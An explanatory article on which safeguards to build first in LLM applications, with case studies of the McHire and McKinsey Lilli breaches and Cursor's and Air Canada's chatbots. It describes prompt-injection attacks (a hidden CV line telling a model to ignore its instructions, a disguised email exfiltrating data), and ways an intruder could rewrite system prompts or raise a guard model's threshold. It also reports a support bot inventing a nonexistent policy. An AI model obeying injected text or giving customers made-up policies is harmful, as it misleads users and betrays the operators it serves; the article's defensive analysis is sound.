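# Which safeguards to build first in applications based on large language models

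## What basic and advanced safeguards are, and what it means to order them

An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the output. Examples include support chatbots, coding assistants and email assistants. Some applications are agents, meaning that the model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. Tools are functions that, for example, query a database, send an email or issue a refund.

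Baseline safeguards, such as login checks, access checks, backups, rate limits and logs, come from ordinary software practice, and most of them would belong in the application even if it contained no language model. Advanced safeguards are specific to language models and take more work or are less well understood. One example is a guard model, a separate model that classifies messages or proposed actions as allowed or not. Other advanced safeguards change the architecture of the whole application so that it tracks which data came from strangers. Most teams can't build every safeguard before launch, so they have to choose which to build first.

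### One request, from customer to reply

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support chat that a kettle arrived broken, gives the order number 48213 and asks for a refund.

The message first reaches ordinary application code, before any model has processed it. The code can confirm that the customer has logged in, limit how many messages the customer sends per minute, and reject messages that are too long. A guard model can also score the message at this stage.

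Next the code assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will receive. The prompt starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, such as that the assistant works for the shop and that refunds are possible within 30 days. These instructions are also a safeguard, though a weak one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) advises developers to keep passwords and private data out of the system prompt, since users may manage to extract it.

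The code then searches the shop's documents and pastes the best matches, such as the returns policy, earlier emails and product reviews, into the same prompt. An access check before the search keeps other customers' emails out of the results. Developers can also mark which parts of the prompt come from outside sources. Microsoft (2025) describes a technique called Spotlighting, which puts random delimiters around the outside text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it.

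The model now produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, which in this example would refund a stated amount on order 48213. The safeguard at this point is whatever resistance to manipulation the model's maker trained into it. The shop's developers can choose the model but can do little to change that resistance.

A tool request is only text until application code acts on it, so that code is a good place for hard limits. Before issuing a refund, for example, the code can check that the order belongs to the customer, cap the amount and hold large refunds for a member of staff to review. Developers can also restrict what the tool itself can do. Aalto University's *Defending LLM Systems*, a course text, recommends giving a tool a separate database account with only the permissions it needs.

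The tool's result goes back into the prompt, and in an agent this cycle may repeat many times. As Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) point out in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, each round can bring in more outside text, which gives an attacker another opportunity. If the agent keeps a memory between conversations, bad text from one can influence the next.

Last, the application displays the reply. This step can leak a customer's data, because browsers fetch images automatically and the address of an image can contain that data, which then reaches whoever runs the server. Code that strips unknown images and links prevents this. Logs of every step let staff work out afterwards what happened.

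The refund cap and the narrow database account both apply the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Under this principle, each user or program gets only the access its task needs. An agent's tasks change from minute to minute, so Díaz and colleagues want its permissions to follow the current request. An agent helping with a short story, for example, could not delete files. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, passes on a stricter rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

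The safeguards along the path form a layered defence, in which one may stop what another misses. An extra layer adds less protection if it misses the same attacks as the others.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from the developer's instructions. In the direct form, the user writes the text, as when the customer with the kettle adds that the manager has already approved a $900 refund and that the 30-day rule no longer applies. In the indirect form, the text is in an email, document or web page that the model reads, and the user may well be the victim. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against the job requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application.

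Attackers have moved on from such blunt commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looks like a routine note about a company restructuring, but partway through it has instructions for the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

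Web developers faced a similar problem decades ago with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries solved this by passing the command and the form input to the database separately, so the database can never run the input as a command. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent. Instructions and data reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model only predicts the next token.

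Model makers put labels into that sequence to mark which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. In that conversation, the style of a passage overrode its label. The classifier gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text.

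Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make agents leak data. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeeded) rose with the same confusion, from 2% where the classifier detected the least to 70% where it detected the most.

Could better training remove the problem? Not completely, according to Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Take some piece of the model's internal representation and try to tell whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally likely, the best possible classifier errs with probability

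P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie inside the model. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are indistinguishable. At a TV of 0.98, the best classifier is still wrong once in a hundred. Some overlap is certain in the model's first layer, because a word such as "help" gets the same representation whoever wrote it. For deeper layers, where the model has combined each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, though the measurements by Ye and colleagues make it easy to believe. They add that an attacker can encode one request in endlessly many ways, while training covers only finitely many.

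The theorem rules out perfect prevention inside the model, but it does not estimate how often attacks succeed or cover code outside the model that decides whether to allow an action. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI similarly expects that some of these attacks on AI browsers, including its own, will persist.

### Rules in code and judgements by models

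A deterministic control is a rule, enforced by ordinary code, that always gives the same result for the same input. For example, when the model requests a refund, the code compares the customer number on the order with that of the logged-in customer and blocks the refund if they differ. Nothing written in the chat can change that result, provided the code takes the logged-in customer's number from the login session and never from the model's text.

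A model-based control relies on a model's judgement. A guard model might give the customer's message a score of 0.91 for "likely injection". If the developer has set the threshold at 0.8, the application stops the message. The same attack in different words might score 0.6 and get through. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch it but would also cause more false blocks, where a safeguard stops a legitimate request.

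Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. The guarantee is narrow, however. Díaz and colleagues describe a rule that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. Such a rule is easy to test, but it cannot distinguish a good $80 purchase from a bad one. In a harder case they describe, sending an email after reading a document may be exactly what the user wanted or may be theft of the document, and a fixed rule cannot separate the two because the steps are the same. A guard model can take context into account, but novel attacks can still get past it. OpenAI compares spotting a well-written injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

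Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prefer deterministic controls wherever developers can state the desired property outside the model. Developers can do this for a rule such as "refunds go only to the buyer", but not for a requirement such as "the assistant gives sound advice about a faulty kettle".

Deterministic safeguards can also be advanced. CaMeL, a research design that Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes, turns the user's request into a small program and runs it in a special interpreter that records where each piece of data came from. Its rules are deterministic, and it is among the most advanced safeguards. A system prompt instruction to ignore commands in documents is model-based, but it is basic because anyone can write it in a minute.

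### Three meanings of "basic"

People call a safeguard basic because engineers understand it well, because it takes little money or effort to add, or because other safeguards rely on it. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that publishes a widely used list of 153 security measures, uses more than one of these meanings. Its *Establishing Essential Cyber Hygiene* (2022) selects a starter group by cost and difficulty. Elsewhere, CIS calls the same group, 56 measures in the current version, the foundation on which the next group builds. The meanings mostly pick out the same measures for an ordinary office network but often different ones for LLM applications, as a rough sorting of five safeguards illustrates.

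| Safeguard | Well understood? | Cheap to add? | Do others rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login check | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Spending limit | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Document permissions in the search index | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Guard model rented from a vendor | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Tracking the origin of all data | Partly | No | Yes |

Document permissions are decades old, but applying them before a search requires storing permissions with every fragment of text in the index. An organization that indexed its archive without them may have to index it again. A rented guard model is easier to add. Microsoft sells one, Prompt Shields, through a single programming interface, so a developer can connect it quickly, but can't predict which attacks it will miss. Tracking the origin of data is new and takes a lot of work, but a rule such as "never send a stranger's text to the payment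 tool" can't be enforced without it. It is therefore one of the most basic safeguards by the third meaning, although it is also one of the most advanced.

### Three meanings of "order"

"Order" can mean the sequence in which checks run on each request. The guidance for AI systems that CIS published in 2026 follows this sequence: clean the inputs, protect context and memory, constrain the agent's reasoning, authorise tool requests, log actions, and review outputs. Running a cheap check before an expensive one saves money on every request, but the sequence is little help in deciding which safeguards to build first. For example, the check on refunds runs late in each request, yet a careful team would still finish it before opening the chat to customers.

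Safeguards can be ordered by when a team builds them or by how much it spends on them, and the two orders can differ. A team might finish its login check in a few days and then spend most of a year's security budget on testing for injection. The order of building matters most where one safeguard depends on another, and the order of spending matters most where money or staff will run out.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the first controls to build for several types of application, and the lists differ considerably. They say a coding assistant with terminal access should start with a sandbox (a closed environment where its commands can do little harm), least privilege, approval of commands and a policy on which code repositories to trust. For a public chatbot without tools, they list abuse monitoring, rate limits, safety filters and adjustments to when the model refuses. Half of these chatbot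 controls depend on a model's judgement, and ordinary access rules have less to restrict when an application has no tools.

### The case for basic first, and the case against

One argument for building baseline safeguards first is that they guard against the most common attacks, which is why CIS tells every organisation to begin with its starter group of measures. Applied to LLM applications, the argument is that an intruder who finds an unprotected database doesn't need to write a clever injection. Baseline safeguards can also be quick to build, since a refund cap may take an afternoon. Other safeguards depend on them too. Checking that an order belongs to the customer is worthless if the application does not know who the customer is, and an alert from a guard model helps little if nobody logged what the agent did next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*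 (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends sandboxing, user permissions and confirmation of sensitive actions for every agent, as far as possible, whatever its design.

Most of their paper, however, describes a different kind of protection, which is the basis for the main objection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want it to be impossible for untrusted text to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. In one of their six patterns, a model with no tools reads outside text and returns its results as named variables. A second model plans the work and uses the tools. It never sees outside text or the contents of the variables, but it can pass the variables to a tool, and ordinary code fills in the contents just before the tool runs. A shop that launched with one model, one prompt and every tool attached cannot add this pattern as another layer and would have to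 restructure the application. David C cites SQL injection as a precedent. It peaked around 2010, after databases had become part of so many websites that it took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults.

Another objection is that some harms have no simple defence at any stage. Microsoft calls the deterministic detection of indirect injection an open research problem. Limiting an agent's powers helps. For riskier uses, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests that no agent should combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. But an email assistant needs all three to read a stranger's message and answer it from the user's files. It could keep all three and ask the user to approve each step, but the Forum warns that people may approve such requests without reading them.

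Those who favor building basic safeguards first can answer that narrow permissions limit the damage even when nobody detects the attack. Critics can reply that an attacker may do plenty of harm with the permissions an agent legitimately needs. Much of this disagreement is empirical and depends on how often intruders get in through ordinary security holes, a frequency that expert rankings of risk may not reflect, and on how much it costs a team to change its architecture after launch.

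## McHire and Lilli: two AI products exposed by ordinary web flaws

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers reached the data behind two widely used AI products: McHire, a hiring chatbot for McDonald's restaurants, and Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. They relied on a guessable password, missing access checks and SQL injection, all of which web developers have known about for decades, and did not manipulate either product's model. An attacker could also have used the SQL injection flaw to disable the safeguards written into Lilli's system prompts.

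### McHire: a default password and a missing check

McHire is a recruitment platform built by Paradox.ai, a company that makes hiring chatbots. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use it, according to the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025). Applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, which collects their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. Carroll and Curry spent only a few hours investigating the platform, after seeing complaints on Reddit that the bot gave nonsensical answers.

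Carroll and Curry first applied for a job and tried prompt injection on the bot, Olivia, but it seemed limited to preset replies. They found no other way in through the applicants' side of the site, so they turned to the login page for restaurant owners. The page directed McDonald's staff to single sign-on, where one company login opens all of an employee's applications, but it also had a small link for Paradox.ai's own team. Carroll and Curry followed the link, typed 123456 as both username and password, and became administrators of a test restaurant. This exposed no applicants, since the restaurant's only employees were Paradox.ai staff.

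The serious damage came from a second flaw. To see what a restaurant manager sees, the researchers applied for a job at their test restaurant and opened the application. The page requested the applicant's record by its number, which was about 64,185,742. When they requested a slightly lower number, the server sent them another McDonald's applicant's record, with name, email address, phone number and home address. The record also contained a token that let anyone log in as that applicant and read the chat.

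The server had confirmed that the request came from a logged-in user, but not that this user was allowed to see this applicant's record. That second step is an object-level access check, in which code compares each requested record with the requester's permissions. The rule that customers can get refunds only on their own orders requires the same kind of check. Specialists call its absence broken object-level authorisation or, in older writing, an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). Developers can easily overlook the flaw because the product works correctly as long as users click only on the links they see.

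The number of people affected is unknown and probably well below 64 million. Carroll and Curry wrote of more than 64 million applicants, but Computing's *McDonald's AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants' details* explains that they inferred the figure from sequential record numbers. It therefore counts applications at most, and one person can apply many times. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) disputes even that description, saying that the records were chat interactions and that most were not tied to a candidate and held no personal information. The researchers opened seven records and found personal data in five, but seven are far too few to settle whether most records held any.

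Both companies responded quickly once the report reached them. Carroll and Curry found no security contact at Paradox.ai, so they emailed people there more or less at random. They reported the flaws at 5:46 pm Eastern time on 30 June 2025, and the password stopped working an hour and three quarters later. Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had fixed both flaws. It also said its records showed no other outsider using the account, and promised a public security contact and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

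McDonald's blamed an "unacceptable vulnerability from a third-party provider", while Paradox.ai's chief legal officer said "We own this", according to AI Magazine's *The blame game between McDonald's and its AI vendor* (2025). Security adviser Adam Pilton points out in Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* that default passwords often go unchanged because vendor and client each expect the other to change them.

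Paradox.ai said that nobody had used the test account since 2019 and that it should have closed the account. Krebs on Security (2025) found that the company's password problems extended beyond this account. In June 2025, malware stole hundreds of passwords, mostly weak or reused, from the device of a Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox.ai accounts of several large clients, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required single sign-on with a second login step since 2020. But the stolen data also included the developer's password for the single sign-on system and a login cookie set to expire in December 2025. Thieves can sometimes use such a cookie to skip the second step.

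Krebs found no sign that anyone had used these credentials against McHire. Still, stolen logins are a common way into any product, and anyone with a working McHire account could exploit the missing record check, however strong the account's password. Paradox.ai passed two well-known security audits in 2019, and its penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, caught neither flaw. The company told Krebs that in 2019 it had not held its contractors to its internal security standards.

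### Lilli: an injection through field names

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 for its more than 43,000 employees, who use it to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. On 28 February 2026, the security startup CodeWall directed an AI agent at Lilli without giving the agent a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the agent first found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, the addresses at which an application accepts requests from other programs. Most endpoints required a login, but 22 did not. One of those 22 stored users' searches in the database and had an SQL injection flaw.

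Lilli's developers used parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, but only for part of each request. A request contains named fields with values, such as a field called "language" with the value "German". Lilli's code kept the values separate from the database command but pasted the field names straight into it. Developers can miss this flaw because the names normally come from the application's own web page, but anyone can bypass the page and send a request with different names.

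D'Angelo explains in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameterised queries cannot fix this, because they protect values and not the names of tables or columns. The usual solution is a fixed list of permitted names, with code that rejects everything else. Such a list is short and deterministic, but a developer has to notice that the application needs one.

The database's error messages revealed the flaw by repeating the field names. CodeWall's agent made fifteen more attempts, learning a little from each error, until the database returned real data. CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of model tokens.

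CodeWall reported access to 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also listed 3.68 million fragments of the documents that Lilli searches for its answers. The agent read individual employees' search histories by combining the injection with a missing object-level access check, the same kind of flaw as in McHire.

### The instructions sat in the same database

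According to CodeWall, the database also held Lilli's system prompts, which contained instructions on how to answer, which sources to cite and what to refuse. The injection allowed an intruder to change data as well as read it, so an intruder could have rewritten the prompts.

Suppose a system prompt forbids an assistant from showing one client's documents to consultants who work for a competitor, and the application loads that prompt from a database for each conversation. An intruder who deletes the rule from the database doesn't have to trick the model, because the model never receives the rule. Training a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, a common defence against direct injection, would not help. It would make the model follow the altered prompt more reliably, because the prompt would still arrive as the developer's instructions.

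The same dependency affects other safeguards. D'Angelo notes that applications may also store retrieval settings and access rules as ordinary database rows. If a guard model's threshold is in such a row, an intruder with write access can raise it until the model blocks nothing. A safeguard loaded from a database is therefore only as secure as write access to that database, however strong the safeguard itself is.

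Nobody has reported that anyone altered Lilli's prompts, and CodeWall says it did only what it needed to confirm each flaw. CodeWall also claims that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, considers this claim too absolute because some organisations log database changes and keep earlier versions of their settings.

Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recommends version histories, integrity checks, access controls and audit trails for prompts. A team can keep the prompts with the source code, so that a colleague has to review every change. It can also store a digital fingerprint of each approved prompt outside the database and have the application refuse any prompt that doesn't match its fingerprint.

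In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe a similar weakness in the public AI assistant of another large organisation, which they do not name. They examined the assistant after the news about McKinsey. Its developers had left a debugging mode switched on, so a malformed request produced an error page that contained the system prompt and the administrator's password. With that password, the researchers could read every conversation and change the assistant's settings. They also found working login tokens that gave access to a directory of millions of employee accounts. They work for a security consultancy and tell potential clients that they would start with "the boring stuff", such as passwords and server settings, and test for prompt injection afterwards.

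### How much did CodeWall reach?

CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the breach sound large. It sells automated attack testing, and its post ends with an invitation to potential customers. Price was its only employee when the story broke, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. By October 2026, the company had raised $4 million, according to SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*.

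Kiledjian finds the flaw credible but its extent unproven, because CodeWall did not publish screenshots or the requests its agent sent. He criticizes CodeWall for not clearly distinguishing between data an intruder could have reached, data they opened and data they took. The figure of 46.5 million messages might be a row count that the agent read from the database without opening the messages. He also doubts the two-hour figure, since this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly.

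Whether the files were exposed is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that CodeWall obtained a list of 728,000 file names. A person close to McKinsey told the paper that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk", but CodeWall maintains that the list also gave download addresses.

McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), the firm added that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data or confidential client information. This finding does not cover employees' own data or the system prompts, and an investigation of this kind can find only what the logs recorded.

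Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended CodeWall's post before publication. If so, the main claims are unlikely to be invented, although McKinsey may have had little interest in correcting every number. The unprotected endpoints and the injection are well supported, but the record counts and the claim that the prompts could be changed come mostly from CodeWall's own account. For a developer deciding what to protect, what an intruder could have reached matters more than what CodeWall opened, because a criminal would not have stopped after confirming the flaw.

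### A familiar kind of flaw can still be hard to find

Lilli had been running for more than two years when CodeWall's agent found the injection. McKinsey's own scanners and outside penetration testers had missed it, Price told The Stack, and so did ZAP, a widely used free scanner that CodeWall tried for comparison. One likely reason is that most testing tools vary the values in a request but not the field names, as Kiledjian notes.

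Baseline safeguards are not always easy to apply. Engineers understand SQL injection very well as a class, but no one at McKinsey found this instance of it. The 22 open endpoints would have been easier to find. Once McKinsey had documented its endpoints, a short script could have called each one without a login and listed those that responded. Some of the 22 may have been open on purpose, but someone could have reviewed a list that short in a day.

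Other safeguards can limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has found. For example, the endpoint with the flaw recorded searches, so its database account probably needed permission only to add rows to one table. Had the account been limited to that, an injection could have filled the table with junk but could not have read the chat messages or changed the prompts.

### What the breach statistics add

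Two break-ins are too few to show how common such failures are, but IBM's yearly report on the cost of data breaches offers some figures. For the 2026 edition, the research firm Ponemon Institute conducted 3,558 interviews about breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 21% of these organisations had an incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier.

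Of the organisations with an AI incident, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, such as permissions based on a person's role or a second login step, as IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports. The figure was 97% in the previous edition, from IBM (2025). These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other organisations lacked such controls too. IBM also reports that 40% of the full sample used access controls on AI models and data, which allows a rough comparison:

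- About 126 of the 602 organisations had an AI incident, and 8% of those, or about 10, had proper controls.
- About 241 organisations in the full sample had access controls, which leaves 231 among the 476 without an AI incident.
- So roughly half of the organisations without an AI incident lacked access controls, compared with 92% of those with one.

This assumes that both questions measured the same thing, but they may not have, since one asked about "proper" controls. People may also judge their controls more harshly after an incident. But organisations that barely use AI have little reason to set up such controls and few AI incidents, so including them would make the gap look smaller than it is among real users of AI. Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach of some kind, so the data cannot show how many firms lacked controls and came to no harm.

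The sample was also not random, and Ponemon believes it favours organisations with more mature security programmes. The answers are self-reported, and IBM, which paid for and analysed the study, sells access-control products. The sample changes each year, which may explain part of the rise from 13% to 21%. Each breach involved between 2,590 and 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), far fewer than were reported for McHire and Lilli.

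The most common causes of AI incidents were compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each, according to IBM's press release (2026). That supports starting with ordinary security, but incidents with prompt injection cost more, averaging $5.89 million compared with $5.25 million for cloud misconfigurations and $4.37 million for compromised interfaces, applications and plug-ins. These averages come from small groups. If the 27% refers to the roughly 126 organisations with AI incidents, each of the two most common causes affected about 34 organisations, and prompt injection affected fewer.

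*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of 3,074 installations of LiteLLM that were reachable from the internet. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program through which an organisation sends requests to many model providers, and it often holds the access keys for all of them. Almost 300 of the installations (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no login at all, which is roughly the same problem as McHire's test account had. Wiz measured this directly, so the figure avoids the problems of self-reporting. However, some of the installations may have been abandoned experiments, and gateways inside private networks may be better or worse protected.

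### Which checks would have stopped each breach

| Check | Product | What it would have prevented | Could it have waited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the unused test account | McHire | The researchers' way in | No |
| Object-level access check | McHire | Reading applications to other restaurants | No |
| Login on every non-public endpoint | Lilli | Use of the flaw by outsiders | No |
| List of permitted field names | Lilli | The injection itself | No |
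| Narrow database permissions | Lilli | Reading chats or changing prompts through the search endpoint | No |
| Fingerprints of approved prompts | Lilli | Use of altered prompts | For a short time |
| Random record numbers | McHire | Easy guessing of other records | Yes |
| Guard model | Both | None of the steps in these attacks | Depends on the product |

At McHire, either of the first two checks would have stopped Carroll and Curry. Without the default password, they would have had no account, and with an object-level check, they would have controlled only a test restaurant. The object-level check protects against more people, because it also limits a curious restaurant manager or a thief who has stolen a manager's password. Paradox.ai could have done both, since closing an old account takes minutes. Random record numbers would have been harder to guess, but they are a poor substitute for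 the object-level check because they can leak through links and logs.

At McKinsey, requiring a login on all 22 endpoints would have shut out CodeWall's agent, but any of the 43,000 employees, or someone with a stolen employee login, could still have used the same injection. A list of permitted field names would have removed the flaw for everyone, but only if someone had noticed it was missing. Narrow database permissions are therefore the most useful of the three safeguards against a flaw nobody knows about. Object-level checks in the application's code would have done little against the injection, because the commands it sends to the database bypass those checks.

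Narrow permissions are also easier to set up early. In a new application, a developer can give each part its own database account as they write it. If 200 endpoints have shared one powerful account for two years, someone first has to work out what each of them needs, and a mistake can break a product that thousands of people use. Some baseline safeguards, like some advanced ones, are therefore worth building early because they are hard to add later.

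Fingerprinting the prompts could have waited a few weeks once the permissions were narrow, though keeping prompts with the source code from the start takes almost no effort. A guard model would not have helped against either attack, because the researchers got their data directly from the servers, bypassing the model. Paradox.ai could reasonably have postponed adding one, because Olivia gave preset replies and had little power to do harm. McKinsey needed one sooner, because Lilli searches more than 100,000 internal documents, any of which could contain hidden instructions. Neither logins nor narrow database permissions would keep those instructions from reaching the model.

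## Cursor's support bot: what lost user trust costs

An LLM application can do harm even when nobody is attacking it, as the support bot for Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding assistant, did in April 2025. The bot told a customer about a company policy that did not exist. Login checks and database permissions would not have prevented this mistake.

### A policy that did not exist

Cursor kept logging programmers out when they moved between a desktop, a laptop and a remote machine. A Reddit user called BrokenToasterOven wrote to support and quickly got an email signed "Sam", saying Cursor was meant for "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The reply sounded official, and the user did not suspect a bot, according to CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025). Other customers took the user's Reddit post as confirmation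 of a new rule. Many of them worked on several machines every day, and some said they would cancel. Moderators of Cursor's Reddit forum later deleted the post.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, then apologised on Reddit. "We have no such policy," he wrote, in a post that Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces. He blamed "a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was checking whether a recent change to session security had caused the logouts. eWeek reports that the change was the cause and that Anysphere now labels AI-written support replies. Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations* adds that the fault was a race condition, a bug that depends on which of two operations finishes first, and that it appeared on slow connections. It also reports that Truell announced refunds for affected users.

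### What would have stopped it

A label was the easiest of the missing safeguards to build. Ordinary code can add a line to every email saying that a bot wrote it. The bot would still have sent the false policy, but readers would have had a reason to doubt it before they treated it as an announcement. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, blamed the missing label in a LinkedIn post, writing that "users hate being tricked by a machine posing as a human" (quoted in Deccan Herald's *AI goes haywire, invents its own policy*, 2025).

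To stop the false statement itself, Anysphere could have tied the bot's answers to published policy. For example, code could search the company's published pages for passages that match the question and paste them into the prompt. The model would have to return the sentence it relied on along with its reply, and code would hold the reply back if that sentence didn't appear word for word in the published pages. Cursor had no one-device rule, so the model would have had nothing to quote. The word-for-word check is a deterministic control, but it confirms only that the sentence exists, not that the reply follows from it.

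The bot also needs a way to hand a conversation over to a person, because someone has to deal with the replies that the check holds back. An employee reading the complaint might have recognised it as a fault report, or at least asked the engineers who had just changed session security. Hand-over costs more than a label because staff have to be available, and companies can do it badly. In *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, a thread on Cursor's own forum, a customer who had suddenly lost access to some models complains that an employee posted an AI reply and locked the discussion, which left no way to follow up. Labelling that reply would not have helped this customer. Cursor staff acknowledged that the quality of support replies was a recurring theme in the thread.

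### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a bill for C$812.02

A wrong answer can also make a company legally liable to pay a customer, as Air Canada found. Jake Moffatt searched the airline's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 in total, applied within the 90 days and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

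British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another.

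The tickets would have cost C$979.48 with bereavement fares, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision is a limited guide to other cases, partly because, as Business Law Today points out, it does not come from a court. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never submitted them, so the decision does not settle whether well-written terms could protect a company. The airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it used either, and in November 2022 the chatbot may well not have used a language model. The reasoning does not depend on that, though, because Rivers treated the chatbot like any other page on the site.

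Labeling the replies as automated would not have helped Moffatt, who knew they came from a chatbot. The link to the correct page did not help either. Requiring the bot to quote the relevant sentence from that page would have been more likely to help, because the rule against claims after travel would have appeared next to the advice that contradicted it.

### The award and the lost customers

The tribunal's award covered only what one customer had lost. When users lose trust, a company can lose future payments from many people, including some whom the wrong answer never harmed. If a subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves two and a half years early, the company loses $600 in revenue, roughly the value of C$812.02 in US dollars. A thousand such departures would cost $600,000, even if none of those subscribers had a legal claim.

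Legal costs can multiply too. A chatbot may repeat the same error to every customer who asks, and each of them may have a claim. A company can estimate those costs by counting the wrong replies in its logs and adding up the refunds. To estimate how many customers will leave, however, it needs to know how much trust they lose after an error and how much they regain.

### How far trust falls after an error

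The best-known experiments on this predate modern chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with between 206 and 1,036 participants each. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students would do, based on their application files. Beforehand, some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

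People who had watched only the model make predictions, and so had seen its errors, rated their confidence in it at 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. People who had seen their own errors did not become significantly less confident in themselves, although their predictions were further off than the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it.

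The drop in confidence was smaller in a study where people guessed how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Human errors were almost twice the size of the model's. People who had watched the model make predictions rated their confidence in it at 3.34, only slightly below the 3.40 among those who had not. When Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the study with 1,036 people, the difference was larger, with ratings of 3.34 and 3.75.

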